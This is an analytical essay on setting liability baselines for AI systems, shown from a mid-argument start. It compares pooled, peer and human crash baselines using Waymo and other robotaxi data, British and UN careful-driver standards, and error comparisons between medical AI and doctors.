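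The difference in liability can be quite extreme. Suppose two companies' cars each drive 100 million miles. The leader's cars injure 50 people and the runner-up's injure 52, with an average loss of $100,000 per person. The leader pays nothing, while the runner-up pays $5.2 million because its cars injured two more people, whose losses came to $200,000. The leader could then charge less and take the runner-up's customers. Newcomers would be at a greater disadvantage. They have less driving data, so their software will probably be inferior at first, and they would pay for every injury while the established leader paid for none. If all the leader's competitors left the market, its system would be the best by default, and it would never be liable.

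This objection is serious but needs some qualification. The runner-up pays no more than it would under strict liability, which many people consider a fair rule. The distortion of competition comes from the leader paying nothing. Under an excess-harm rule the runner-up would pay only $200,000, which would remove most of the unfairness. Wagner's argument is therefore strongest against an all-or-nothing rule that uses the best system as its baseline. A more forgiving peer baseline, such as the average, would let more than one company avoid liability.

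### The better product in European law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) addresses part of Wagner's concern. It expressly treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a court may not find a product defective solely because a better one exists. The 1985 directive had a similar rule, but it covered only better products that came out later. The new rule also covers better products that were already on the market, as well as updates and upgrades.

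This rules out a pure best-algorithm test. If one company's cars brake slightly sooner than everyone else's, that alone doesn't make the others defective. But a court may consider the better product together with other circumstances. The directive's general test is whether the product provides the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. If nearly every manufacturer had fixed a dangerous braking fault cheaply, a victim could argue that people were entitled to expect the fix from the rest.

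The directive therefore leaves the standard open, without adopting a human or peer baseline, but forbids one shortcut for finding a defect.

### Diamantis's pooled baseline

Diamantis wants a number that a court can calculate. In many fields there are too few algorithms to produce a meaningful baseline of their own, so the solution is to combine them with people. If each actor i has exposure Eᵢ and rate of harm rᵢ, the pooled baseline is

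b = Σ(Eᵢ × rᵢ) / ΣEᵢ

The measure is the total harm that people and machines cause in an activity, divided by the total amount of the activity.

The following hypothetical market has human drivers and two self-driving systems, A and B. Together they drive a billion miles in each period.

| | Early miles (millions) | Crashes per million | Crashes | Later miles (millions) | Crashes per million | Crashes |
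|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 990 | 4 | 3,960 | 200 | 4 | 800 |
| System A | 8 | 2 | 16 | 700 | 1 | 700 |
| System B | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| All | 1,000 | 3.986 | 3,986 | 1,000 | 1.7 | 1,700 |

In the early period the pooled baseline is 3.986 crashes per million miles. A is well below it and B is above it, so only B's developer is liable. With so few machines on the road, the baseline differs negligibly from the human rate of 4. The size of B's fleet matters more, because a system exactly as safe as people would have ten or more crashes in 2 million miles about 28% of the time. B's developer may therefore have been unlucky.

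In the later period, people drive much less and both systems have improved, so the baseline has fallen to 1.7. B now crashes half as often as human drivers, but its developer is still liable. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the developer pays for all 200 of B's crashes. Under an excess-harm rule, it pays for the equivalent of 30, because B exceeds the baseline by 0.3 crashes per million miles over 100 million miles.

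Diamantis claims that this standard provides a baseline even when there are very few comparable algorithms, and that it becomes more demanding as algorithms improve and spread. The example supports both claims. The baseline also changes gradually, without the sudden switch from people to machines in the European finding. Diamantis also claims that the standard gives companies a reason to release all the algorithms that make us safer overall, and only those. This is roughly right at the beginning, when nearly all driving is human, because a system that takes over human miles reduces crashes if its crash rate is below the baseline and increases them if its rate is above it.

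Whether system B makes the roads safer depends on who would otherwise drive its miles. Suppose B has 200 crashes in 100 million miles, where human drivers would have 400 and system A would have 100. B prevents 200 crashes if it replaces only human drivers, but adds 100 if it replaces only A. It makes the roads safer as long as people would otherwise drive more than a third of its miles, yet a standard that compares B with A treats it as negligent even then. An all-or-nothing rule could therefore drive out a system that saves lives, for example in towns that A doesn't serve.

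The claim about "only" is also too strong, because liability isn't a ban. If B's developer earns enough to pay for 200 crashes and still make a profit, it can stay in business with a system that makes things worse, though damages make this less attractive. The argument that a company should be free to carry on if it pays for all the harm it does is an argument for strict liability and has little to do with the baseline.

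Human drivers crash four times per million miles in the later period, far more often than B does, but the pooled standard applies only to AI. People would presumably remain under ordinary negligence. A pedestrian hit by a careful human driver would therefore have no claim, while one hit by B would have a good claim under either version of the rule. One could defend this difference by arguing that companies can improve software for a whole fleet at once, whereas millions of drivers can't improve together. But it still gives B's customers a reason to go back to driving themselves if B's developer passes its costs on to them.

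In the interview with Corporate Crime Reporter, Diamantis describes the baseline more simply, as the number of accidents per mile driven in the United States today. In tasks like driving, people and software may remain distinct enough for such a count. When professionals use AI in their own work, the "human" results in the pool partly reflect the AI's performance.

A standard that updates itself has an advantage over a figure in a statute because lawmakers don't have to amend it. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that lawmakers who regulate fast-moving technology have to guess at the pace and path of innovation, and that their rules go out of date because changing them is so slow. Dickinson would rather leave AI to the general law of torts. The warning applies with some force to Geistfeld's threshold if a legislature enacts it, since someone would have to amend the law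 when twice as safe was no longer demanding enough. A pooled baseline falls automatically, but its formula can become outdated too, because it works quite differently when machines do 1% of the driving than when they do 80%.

### When one system does most of the driving

The formula works worst when one company dominates. In the later period A does 70% of the driving, so its own results have 70% of the weight in the baseline a court would judge it against. If A's rate rises by 1, the baseline rises by 0.7.

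Let s be A's share of all driving and let c be the combined rate of everyone else. The pooled baseline is then b = s × r + (1 − s) × c, where r is A's rate. Subtracting this from r gives

r − b = (1 − s) × (r − c)

A's crash rate is above the pooled baseline exactly when it is above the combined rate of everyone else. In the example, everyone else has 1,000 crashes in 300 million miles, or about 3.3 per million, mostly because of the human drivers. A's rate could therefore rise from 1 to 3.3 per million, and its fleet's crashes from 700 to more than 2,300, without making its developer liable. An all-or-nothing rule would not deter a developer from spending less on safety until the fleet was nearly as dangerous as human drivers.

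The deterioration would also help B. If A's rate rose to 3, the baseline would rise to 3.1, and B, still at 2, would no longer be liable. B's developer would have done nothing to deserve this, just as it did nothing wrong when A's improvement lowered the baseline.

A natural remedy is a leave-one-out baseline, which excludes the results of the company being judged. This doesn't change whether A's developer is liable, because the equation shows that A exceeds one baseline exactly when it exceeds the other. It does change how much the developer owes under an excess-harm rule. If A's rate were 3.5, the pooled baseline would be 3.45, and the developer would pay for the equivalent of 35 crashes out of 2,450. With A's own results left out, it would pay for about 117.

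Neither version solves the larger problem that A has no good competitors. If A did all the driving, its rate would always equal the pooled baseline and its developer would never be liable. Excluding A would leave no baseline. A legislature could keep using the last available human rate, but that brings back the complaint that human performance is too low a standard. Negligence or strict liability would work better for a monopolist, because neither requires comparison with a rival.

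### Mean, median, best or percentile

Suppose instead that there are several systems of similar size and a legislature wants to compare them only with one another. It still has to decide how good a company must be. The table applies four baselines to five hypothetical systems that drive equal distances and have 0.5, 1.6, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.5 crashes per million miles. The 80th percentile here is the rate that four of the five systems do not exceed.

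| Peer baseline | Value | Systems above it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.7 | 1.9, 2.0 and 2.5 | One unusual system can move it |
| Median | 1.9 | 2.0 and 2.5 | Almost half can fail even if all are very safe |
| Best | 0.5 | 1.6, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.5 | Every system but the leader fails |
| 80th percentile | 2.0 | 2.5 | Most systems pass even if all are dangerous |

One unusually good or bad system can shift the mean. Here a single excellent system lowers it so much that three of the five exceed it. If the worst rate rose from 2.5 to 4.5, the mean would rise to 2.1, and the systems at 1.9 and 2.0 would pass without having improved. The median would stay at 1.9. That stability is useful in court because a company can't attribute the result to one unusual competitor.

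But a median standard doesn't take into account the size of the differences. Suppose that all five systems became a hundred times safer. Two of them would still be above the median, and an all-or-nothing rule would still make their developers pay for every crash, although the gap between them and the others might be too small to matter. Setting the cutoff at a percentile further down the ranking would leave fewer companies in this position but wouldn't eliminate the problem. It would also give the rest of the industry less reason to improve. In the example, the companies at 1.6 and 2.0 both pass, although the leader has shown that 0.5 is possible.

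The best system is the only one of the four baselines that uses this information fully. That baseline might be reasonable if the leader's method were cheap and available to all, but it is too strict if the leader's cars are safer because they carry sensors that cost more than most customers can pay. Hand's formula would take that cost into account, but none of these statistics do. An excess-harm rule would limit the damage from choosing the wrong baseline, since a company slightly behind the leader would pay only a little.

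With fewer companies, the choice between the mean and the median becomes rather artificial. If there are only two systems of equal size, the mean and the median are both halfway between them, and the worse system always fails. If there are three, the median is the middle company's own rate, so that company can never exceed it. Diamantis had such small pools in mind when proposing to add people to them, and they are likely to be the norm in a young industry.

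## How is a human baseline measured for self-driving cars?

Driving is the easiest task for testing a human baseline because crash records exist for both human drivers and robotaxis. Police write crash reports, state agencies estimate how many miles people drive, and robotaxi companies must report their crashes to NHTSA. Waymo combines these records in a comparison covering 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

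Comparing a self-driving fleet with human drivers requires the number of crashes and miles driven for each group, but it is hard to get data measured the same way for both.

### Making the rates comparable

Data on the fleet's crashes come from reports under NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01. The order requires operators of automated driving systems to report any contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death, regardless of fault. In June 2026, for example, a speeding SUV swerved across two lanes in Scottsdale, Arizona, and hit a Waymo car waiting at a red light. Waymo had to report the crash because the SUV's driver went to the hospital, according to the filing reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.

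Many minor collisions go unreported, so Waymo focuses on crashes that injure or kill someone or set off an airbag. Company reports and police records both capture these crashes fairly well.

Many human crashes that injure someone are never reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% go unreported, so the human rate from police data has to be multiplied by 1/0.68, or about 1.47. Waymo makes this correction for injury crashes but not for the other two categories, because nobody has a good estimate of underreporting for airbag crashes. The correction is based on a national estimate and may not suit every city. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers with the correction and would still have about 74% fewer without it.

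Counting crashes rather than crashed vehicles can distort the result even more. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, police record one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts only its own cars' miles, so a fair human baseline counts crashed vehicles. In 2022, vehicles in the United States traveled 3.2 trillion miles, and police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles.

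A court could easily use a human baseline that is too low because it counts each collision once, however many vehicles are involved. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), for instance, gives a baseline of this kind, about 2.1 crashes per million miles. Measured against it, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would appear to crash about 75% more often than they do, and its owner would be liable.

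Then there is the question of where the fleet drives. Waymo uses crashes and mileage from the counties it serves, limited to passenger vehicles and to the kinds of road its cars use, without freeways. Because some neighborhoods are more dangerous than others, it also weights the human rate by its own driving. If the fleet drives mₖ of its M miles in area k, where people crash at the rate hₖ, the baseline is

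b = Σ(mₖ × hₖ) / M

The human baseline is the crash rate that average local drivers would have had if they had driven the fleet's miles. It depends heavily on where the fleet drives. Waymo's baseline for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Its cars in Phoenix have 0.56 injury crashes per million miles, which is 71% below the Phoenix baseline. If they were compared with the San Francisco baseline instead, the reduction would appear to be 92%.

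It also makes the overall result depend heavily on one city. San Francisco supplies 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes that human drivers would have had over those miles. If the true human rate there were half of Waymo's figure, the overall reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 76%.

Waymo still can't adjust the human baseline for time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so a fleet would look worse than it is if it did more of its driving at night than other cars do, and better if it did less. Robotaxis also spend part of their time empty, which makes a crash less likely to injure someone. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The reply is fairly convincing, because the reduction in airbag crashes is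 almost the same as the reduction in injury crashes.

### What the comparisons have found

Waymo's own researchers have done most of this work. Their first peer-reviewed comparison, by Kusano and colleagues in 2024, covered 7.1 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes its findings as 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark. In 2025 they extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the British government's consultation on safety principles for self-driving cars, cites the results as 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists.

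Waymo has since applied the same methods to nearly five times as many miles. The table gives the results to June 2026, with counts calculated from the rates and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals come from treating crashes as independent random events (a Poisson model) and the human rate as exact.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
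|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

Treating the human rate as exact does little harm, because people drive so many more miles than self-driving cars that chance hardly affects their rate. But the intervals account only for chance, so even a large error in the correction for unreported crashes would not widen them.

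The improvement is uneven across types of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169, and rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of the fleet's injury crashes. Waymo's cars had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag where human drivers would have had 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

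Waymo also combines the miles driven by every version of its software since it began operating without human drivers. This gives it a larger sample, but the resulting rate averages the current version with retired ones. If a new version were twice as dangerous as the last, the combined rate would take a long time to show it. Under a liability rule that used the combined rate, a company's earlier record would protect it from liability for a while after its software became more dangerous.

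### Insurance claims and outside checks

Insurance claims provide a second measure that doesn't rely on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re has led two studies of third-party liability claims with Waymo, using Waymo's data. Three of the first study's six authors also appear on Waymo's own crash papers, so the work isn't independent, although an insurer has its own reasons to want the answer. In that study, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers over 3.8 million miles, and no injury claims.

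The second study covers 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general. Compared with the newest human-driven cars, which have modern driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These figures imply that the newest human-driven cars have roughly 14% fewer property damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general. Better vehicles therefore explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

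Insurance claims suit a liability rule better than crash counts do in one respect, because they tend to reflect who was at fault. If a driver rams a stationary robotaxi, the crash is included in the robotaxi's count, but the driver will seldom have a claim against its insurer. But claims also depend on whether people file them and how the company settles them.

Outside researchers disagree on the human crash rate. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover compared robotaxis in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers, arguably their closest human equivalent. They used Uber's crashes and mileage from a California regulator to calculate a human rate of 15.5 crashes per million miles. Two university estimates for Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, were 36.2 and 50.5. Waymo's driverless cars, with about a million miles at the time, had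 a rate of 14.1. Depending on the human estimate used, they crashed either slightly less often than ride-hail drivers or less than a third as often. Cruise's driverless cars had a higher rate than all three human estimates, at 58.6 in its pilot and 63.9 in its later commercial service.

That study counted all crashes, including trivial ones, which human drivers report least consistently. Its results are more a reason for caution about baselines for minor harm than a reason to doubt the later injury figures. They also show that one company's results can't be assumed to hold for the whole industry.

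*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the share of crashes of each type, so it doesn't need mileage data. It covers every company that files under NHTSA's order. If Waymo's rates are right, intersection crashes should make up 8% of its injury crashes, compared with 39% for human drivers. The paper reports that its results agree in direction with the mileage-based ones. This supports Waymo's rates but can't confirm the overall rate, because a company that claimed twice its real mileage would halve its crash rate without changing its mix of crashes.

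Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, also objects that Waymo's mileage is a tiny fraction of the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive in a year, about 0.004% by the group's figure in The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*. As a point about sample size, this is mostly mistaken. Whether the sample is large enough depends on how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same miles, which for injuries is over a thousand. The objection is stronger as a point about coverage, because a court in Minnesota can learn little from a record of driving on city streets with almost no snow, and it is strongest as a point about deaths.

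### Why deaths are still uncertain

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, published a calculation that has shaped this debate ever since. Americans were then dying in crashes at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a fleet's true death rate is λ per mile, the chance that it drives M miles without a death is

P(no deaths) = e^(−λM)

For a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers, this chance drops to 5% when M is about 3 divided by λ, or 275 million miles. The company would have to drive that far without a death to say, with 95% confidence, that its fleet was no more dangerous than human drivers.

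One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. A very safe fleet can also fail through bad luck. If its true death rate were a fifth of the human rate, it would still have about a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles.

By June 2026 Waymo's fleet had driven 271.3 million miles, almost exactly the distance in the original calculation. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would cause about three deaths over that distance. Seven or more deaths would be good evidence that Waymo's fleet was more dangerous than that, while one to six wouldn't show whether it was safer or more dangerous. Even zero deaths would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that it was safer. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths, and it doesn't publish a separate comparison for them. Its category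 for serious injury or death contains three crashes, so at most three were fatal, which doesn't rule out a death rate near the human one.

The human death rate has ranged between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*. It covers all driving, including on freeways, and counts deaths, whereas a fair comparison would count vehicles involved in fatal crashes on the streets that robotaxis use. The figure of 275 million miles is therefore best treated as a rough guide.

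There are so few deaths that classifying a single crash differently can change the result. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him against a Waymo car in the opposite lane, and he died, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's usual method would count this death because it counts crashes in which something touches its car, regardless of fault. Most people would say that Waymo's car didn't cause the death, but leaving it out would be fair only if the human baseline also left out similar deaths, which is hard to do with police data.

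Indirect evidence makes it unlikely that Waymo's fleet kills people as often as human drivers do. Serious injuries have fallen by 95%, and fatal crashes usually resemble those that cause serious injuries. The cars have no human driver who could be drunk, and Waymo designs them to keep to the speed limit. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in them. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But a simulation can only include dangers that its designers thought of or that have already killed someone, and self-driving cars may introduce new ones.

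Waymo is adding miles fast enough that the question may be answered soon. Its fleet drove about 90 million miles in its four older cities in the first half of 2026. Companies that have driven only a few million miles are much further from an answer.

### Which human driver?

All of the Waymo crash rates above are compared with those of the average driver, a baseline that includes drunk and sleepy drivers. Waymo defends this choice by saying it wants to know how its cars change the current level of safety. That is the right question for public health, but a court deciding what a company owes an injured person might reasonably hold the company to a higher standard than the average driver.

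Waymo has long used stricter comparisons for other purposes. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a benchmark based on a "nominal safe driver" in some situations, because an automated system would easily outperform drivers at their worst.

A careful and competent driver would be a more demanding baseline, but calculating a crash rate for such drivers requires knowing how many miles they drive, which nobody records. Police reports may show that a driver who crashed was drunk, but not how far other drunk drivers drove without crashing.

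This obstacle is smaller than it looks. Let p be the share of crashes that happen to careless or impaired drivers, and q the share of miles they drive. The rate for everyone else is then

b(careful) = b × (1 − p) / (1 − q)

and since q can't be negative, this is never less than b × (1 − p). If careless drivers have 40% of the crashes, the careful driver's rate is at least 60% of the average, however few miles the careless ones drive. Waymo's rate for injury crashes is 18% of the average. It would therefore beat the careful driver as well, unless careless drivers accounted for more than 82% of all crashes. For a fleet at 70% of the average, by contrast, the choice between the two baselines could decide the case.

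The third possible baseline is a modelled driver who is always attentive. Waymo models a "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict" driver, who is sober and watching the danger as it develops. Real people drive like this only some of the time, so there is no group of such drivers whose crashes and miles could be counted. Waymo instead simulates how the modelled driver would have reacted in a particular crash or near miss. Because each simulation covers one event and doesn't produce a crash rate, this method is open to Wagner's objection that machines and people fail in different situations.

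### The modelled driver in Santa Monica

Waymo made an argument of this kind when it claimed that an attentive human would have hit the child in Santa Monica at about 14 mph, instead of under 6 mph. Investigators' later publications show how much the result depends on the model's starting point.

NHTSA first described the child as running out from behind a double-parked SUV. But the NTSB, which has video from the car and from a school camera, says five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The child got out of the last one and ran across between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The collision happened where the limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. At 17 mph, a car covers that distance in about 1.6 seconds. Waymo's car was within the 25 mph limit, but the same speed would have been over the limit in the school zone.

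If two cars are both going 17 mph and brake equally hard (at 0.7 g, say), the one that hits the child at 14 mph began braking about 0.3 seconds later than the one that hits at 6 mph. A computer could plausibly react that much faster than a person. The impact at 14 mph would also have more than five times the energy, so the advantage is real.

Approach speed matters even more. If the same modelled driver had been going 12 mph when the child appeared at the same distance, the driver would have stopped before reaching her. This holds for any reaction time longer than a third of a second, which every human driver needs. Waymo's wording suggests that the model takes the car's approach speed as given. If so, the always-attentive driver is a strict baseline for reactions but can be a lenient one for judgment, such as choosing how fast to approach.

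The Robot Report noted that the 14 mph figure was difficult to verify because Waymo had not released video of the crash. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't give an impact speed. In September 2026 the agency still listed all aspects of the crash as under investigation and had not determined a probable cause. NHTSA's separate inquiry is examining how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools at drop-off and pick-up times, and what the car did after the impact.

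### What British and UN rules have chosen

Lawmakers who have had to choose a human baseline have mostly chosen the careful driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which the law firm CMS dates to 20 May 2024, requires the government to publish safety principles for deciding which vehicles may drive themselves. The principles must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer.

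The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had put forward three options for how safe self-driving vehicles should be: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. All respondents agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. When an earlier government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

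The government's draft principles of June 2026, in *Automated vehicles*, set the standard at that of a careful and competent driver, although the Act allows a higher one. Nobody could tell officials how to measure a higher standard, and they feared it would delay the technology and depart from international standards. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026.

The draft also rejects a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British fleets are too small to produce meaningful statistics soon, local police data are unreliable in places, and collision rates come too late to help decide whether to allow a vehicle on the road. The draft relies instead on behavior, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority takes a similar approach to automated lane-keeping. It defines a careful and competent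 driver as one good enough to enter the training program for driving examiners.

The British government must report every year on how safely self-driving vehicles have performed. The tenth draft principle says that any comparison with human drivers should use similar places and circumstances, and drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Waymo's published baseline would meet the condition on places and circumstances but not the one on drivers, because it includes all drivers.

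The UN's new rules on automated driving set much the same standard. UN News (2026) reported that the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted them in June, with support from China, the European Union, Japan, Britain and the United States. Manufacturers must show through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* adds that manufacturers need an audited safety management system and may not use software that modifies itself while the vehicle is driving.

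One part of the package, UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) gave notice on 30 July that the regulation takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. A companion text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, leaves countries such as Canada to write the rules into their own law.

Both sets of rules govern whether a vehicle may go on the road, not who pays after a crash, so they don't have to specify a crash rate for the careful driver. Examiners can judge the vehicle's behavior instead. A relative performance standard does need a crash rate, to use as the value of b. A legislature that wanted to hold robotaxi companies to the careful driver's record would have to estimate that record from the average driver's, for example by subtracting the crashes of drivers the police found drunk or distracted,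 and then defend the estimate in court.

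## Is there a usable baseline for medical AI and general-purpose models?

After driving, medicine is the most promising field for finding a baseline. Hospitals know how many patients they examine and eventually learn about many of their mistakes, and researchers have begun to compare AI with doctors directly. But a wrong diagnosis, unlike most crashes, can go unnoticed for years, and some are never discovered.

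Some of these comparisons would make very bad baselines. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which the diagnostician asks questions and orders tests one at a time. Their AI system reached the right diagnosis in 80% of cases, while generalist physicians averaged 20%. But the journal chooses these cases because they are hard, and the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or search engines. If a court used the physicians' 80% error rate as the baseline, a system that misdiagnosed three patients in four would pass.

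The Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening is much more useful, because it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups in ordinary practice. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, two radiologists read the scans that software rated as riskier, and one read the rest. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that the radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, while false alarms were almost equal, at 1.5% and 1.4%. A hospital deciding whether to adopt the software needs these figures, but they describe radiologists and software working together, so they don't give an error rate for the software itself.

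### Misses and false alarms

In MASAI, the software helped find more cancers with almost no increase in false alarms. But often a system does better on one kind of error and worse on the other. Suppose 10,000 people have a scan and 100 of them have cancer. The table compares doctors with a hypothetical program at two settings. At the low setting, the program flags anything slightly suspicious, and at the high setting, it flags only clear cases.

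| | Missed cancers | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 20 | 500 | 520 |
| Program, low setting | 10 | 800 | 810 |
| Program, high setting | 35 | 200 | 235 |

If H counts every error, the program is far better than doctors at the high setting and far worse at the low one. If H counts only missed cancers, the order is reversed. A legislature could count each missed cancer as w false alarms. The low setting does the least harm if w is above 30, the high setting does if w is below 20, and the doctors do if w is between 20 and 30.

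Courts already assign dollar values to injuries, and w could be set from those values. If a missed cancer costs a patient $300,000 on average and a needless biopsy costs $5,000, w is 60, and the program should run at the low setting. But the right weight differs between a fast-growing tumor in a woman of 40 and a slow one in a man of 85. A single figure for all patients would make some developers liable for choosing a setting that was right for their patients.

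Doctors might not have to use a system even if it made fewer errors of both kinds. In *From Optional to Obligatory*, published on Oxford Law Blogs, the legal scholar Amelie Sophie Berz argues that statistical superiority alone does not create such a duty in English law. A negligence court weighs a risk against the burden of avoiding it, and a clinician may not know how large the risk is, since the developer's test data may not resemble her patients. She would also have to compare the device with her own skill, which may be well above or below average.

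Berz thinks a duty to use a device would usually require information about its training data and limits, while a duty to follow a particular answer would require some explanation of how the device reached it. Guidance from a public body such as NICE, whose guidelines help set the standard of care in British medicine, could relieve individual doctors of part of the work of evaluating this information.

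A developer knows far more than a doctor about its own system's errors, so Berz's argument is a weaker objection to a rule that judges developers. The mismatch between test patients and real ones is a problem whether the rule judges doctors or developers. Software that is wrong for 4% of patients at a teaching hospital might be wrong for 9% at a clinic with older scanners. Comparing the clinic's error rate with a baseline from the teaching hospital would then measure the difference between the two sites as much as the quality of the software.

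### When doctors use the model

A human baseline assumes that people do the task without the system under judgment. Ramakrishnan objects that this will soon stop being true in the professions. Suppose that nearly all competent doctors use a model, M, to diagnose a certain illness. M gives one of them a wrong answer that harms a patient, and the patient sues M's developer. If the court compares M's error rate with that of the profession, it is comparing M mostly with itself, so it can't find M negligent. The patient would instead have to show that her doctor was careless. That would be difficult, because a malpractice jury may ask only whether the doctor departed from customary practice, as Choi explains in *AI Malpractice* (2024), and using M would by then be customary.

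The arithmetic is the same as for a robotaxi company that does most of the driving. If the doctors who use M accept its answers and a few others still work unaided, M's error rate is higher than the profession's exactly when it is higher than that of the unaided doctors. Ramakrishnan's conclusion is therefore strictly true only when everyone uses M, or when the court takes the typical doctor as its standard. But when nearly everyone uses M, its error rate can be only slightly higher than the profession's. If M is wrong 8% of the time, unaided doctors are wrong 5% of the time, and M supplies 95% of diagnoses, the baseline is 7.85%. Under an excess-harm rule, the developer would pay for about 2% of M's errors. With a leave-one-out baseline of 5%, it would pay for nearly 38%.

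A leave-one-out baseline can mislead, however, if the doctors left in it aren't typical. The last 5% who work without M may be unusually skilled specialists or doctors in clinics that can't afford it.

The comparison can also be too harsh on the developer. If doctors catch many of M's mistakes, the profession's error rate will be lower than M's own. M could then fail the comparison because it is measured against an error rate that it helped to lower.

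A legislature could avoid this circularity by freezing the baseline at doctors' error rate before M arrived. But for many diagnoses, nobody properly measured that rate at the time. The frozen figure would also go out of date. Suppose doctors used to be wrong 5% of the time, and better scanners alone would have cut that to 3%. A model with a 4% error rate would pass, even though doctors without it would now do better.

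Another possibility is to keep measuring doctors who work unaided, as the MASAI trial did with half its patients. This gives a current baseline but can harm patients. Radiologists found about 75 fewer cancers in the trial's standard group than in the group with software. No one could have known this beforehand, but a hospital that does know can hardly justify giving some patients worse care just to provide courts with a baseline. Doctors who seldom work unaided may also get out of practice, which would lower the baseline each year.

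Doctors could provide a baseline by diagnosing stored cases without AI, which would put no patient at risk. Courts would then depend on tests of human performance, and AI researchers' experience with such tests is not encouraging.

### How good are human baselines in AI testing?

Many published tests of AI have no human baseline. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 101 reports that introduced tests in which a model answers questions about images. They found that 52 reports gave no human result, and another 28 gave a score without the number of people behind it. Only one mentioned a time limit. They note that the original studies may have been careful, but nobody can tell from the reports how the studies were run. A frozen historical baseline would often have the same defect.

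They then measured how much the missing details matter by having 153 people answer questions about images under four sets of conditions. People who saw an image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question were right 66.9% of the time. People who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked were right 81.0% of the time. Of the 20 AI models that took the same test, 13 beat the first group and 6 beat the second.

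Accuracy also depended on changes less extreme than an 80-millisecond glimpse, which no court would use to set a standard of care. When people had unlimited time but read the question only after the image had gone, their accuracy was 75.8%, about five points below the best condition. A radiologist's accuracy could plausibly depend similarly on whether she reads the patient's history before the scan and how many minutes she has to read the scan. A five-point difference could easily decide a case against a developer.

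The choice of people for a human baseline matters as much as the test conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions and tools as the AI. That sample is sensible for measuring general progress toward human-level AI, but it is useless for judging a diagnostic system because most such adults can't read a mammogram. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) warns that human baselines can imply a single standard of human ability. It adds that a baseline from the whole world population, which includes babies and people with cognitive decline, may be easier for AI to meet than one from educated, healthy adults.

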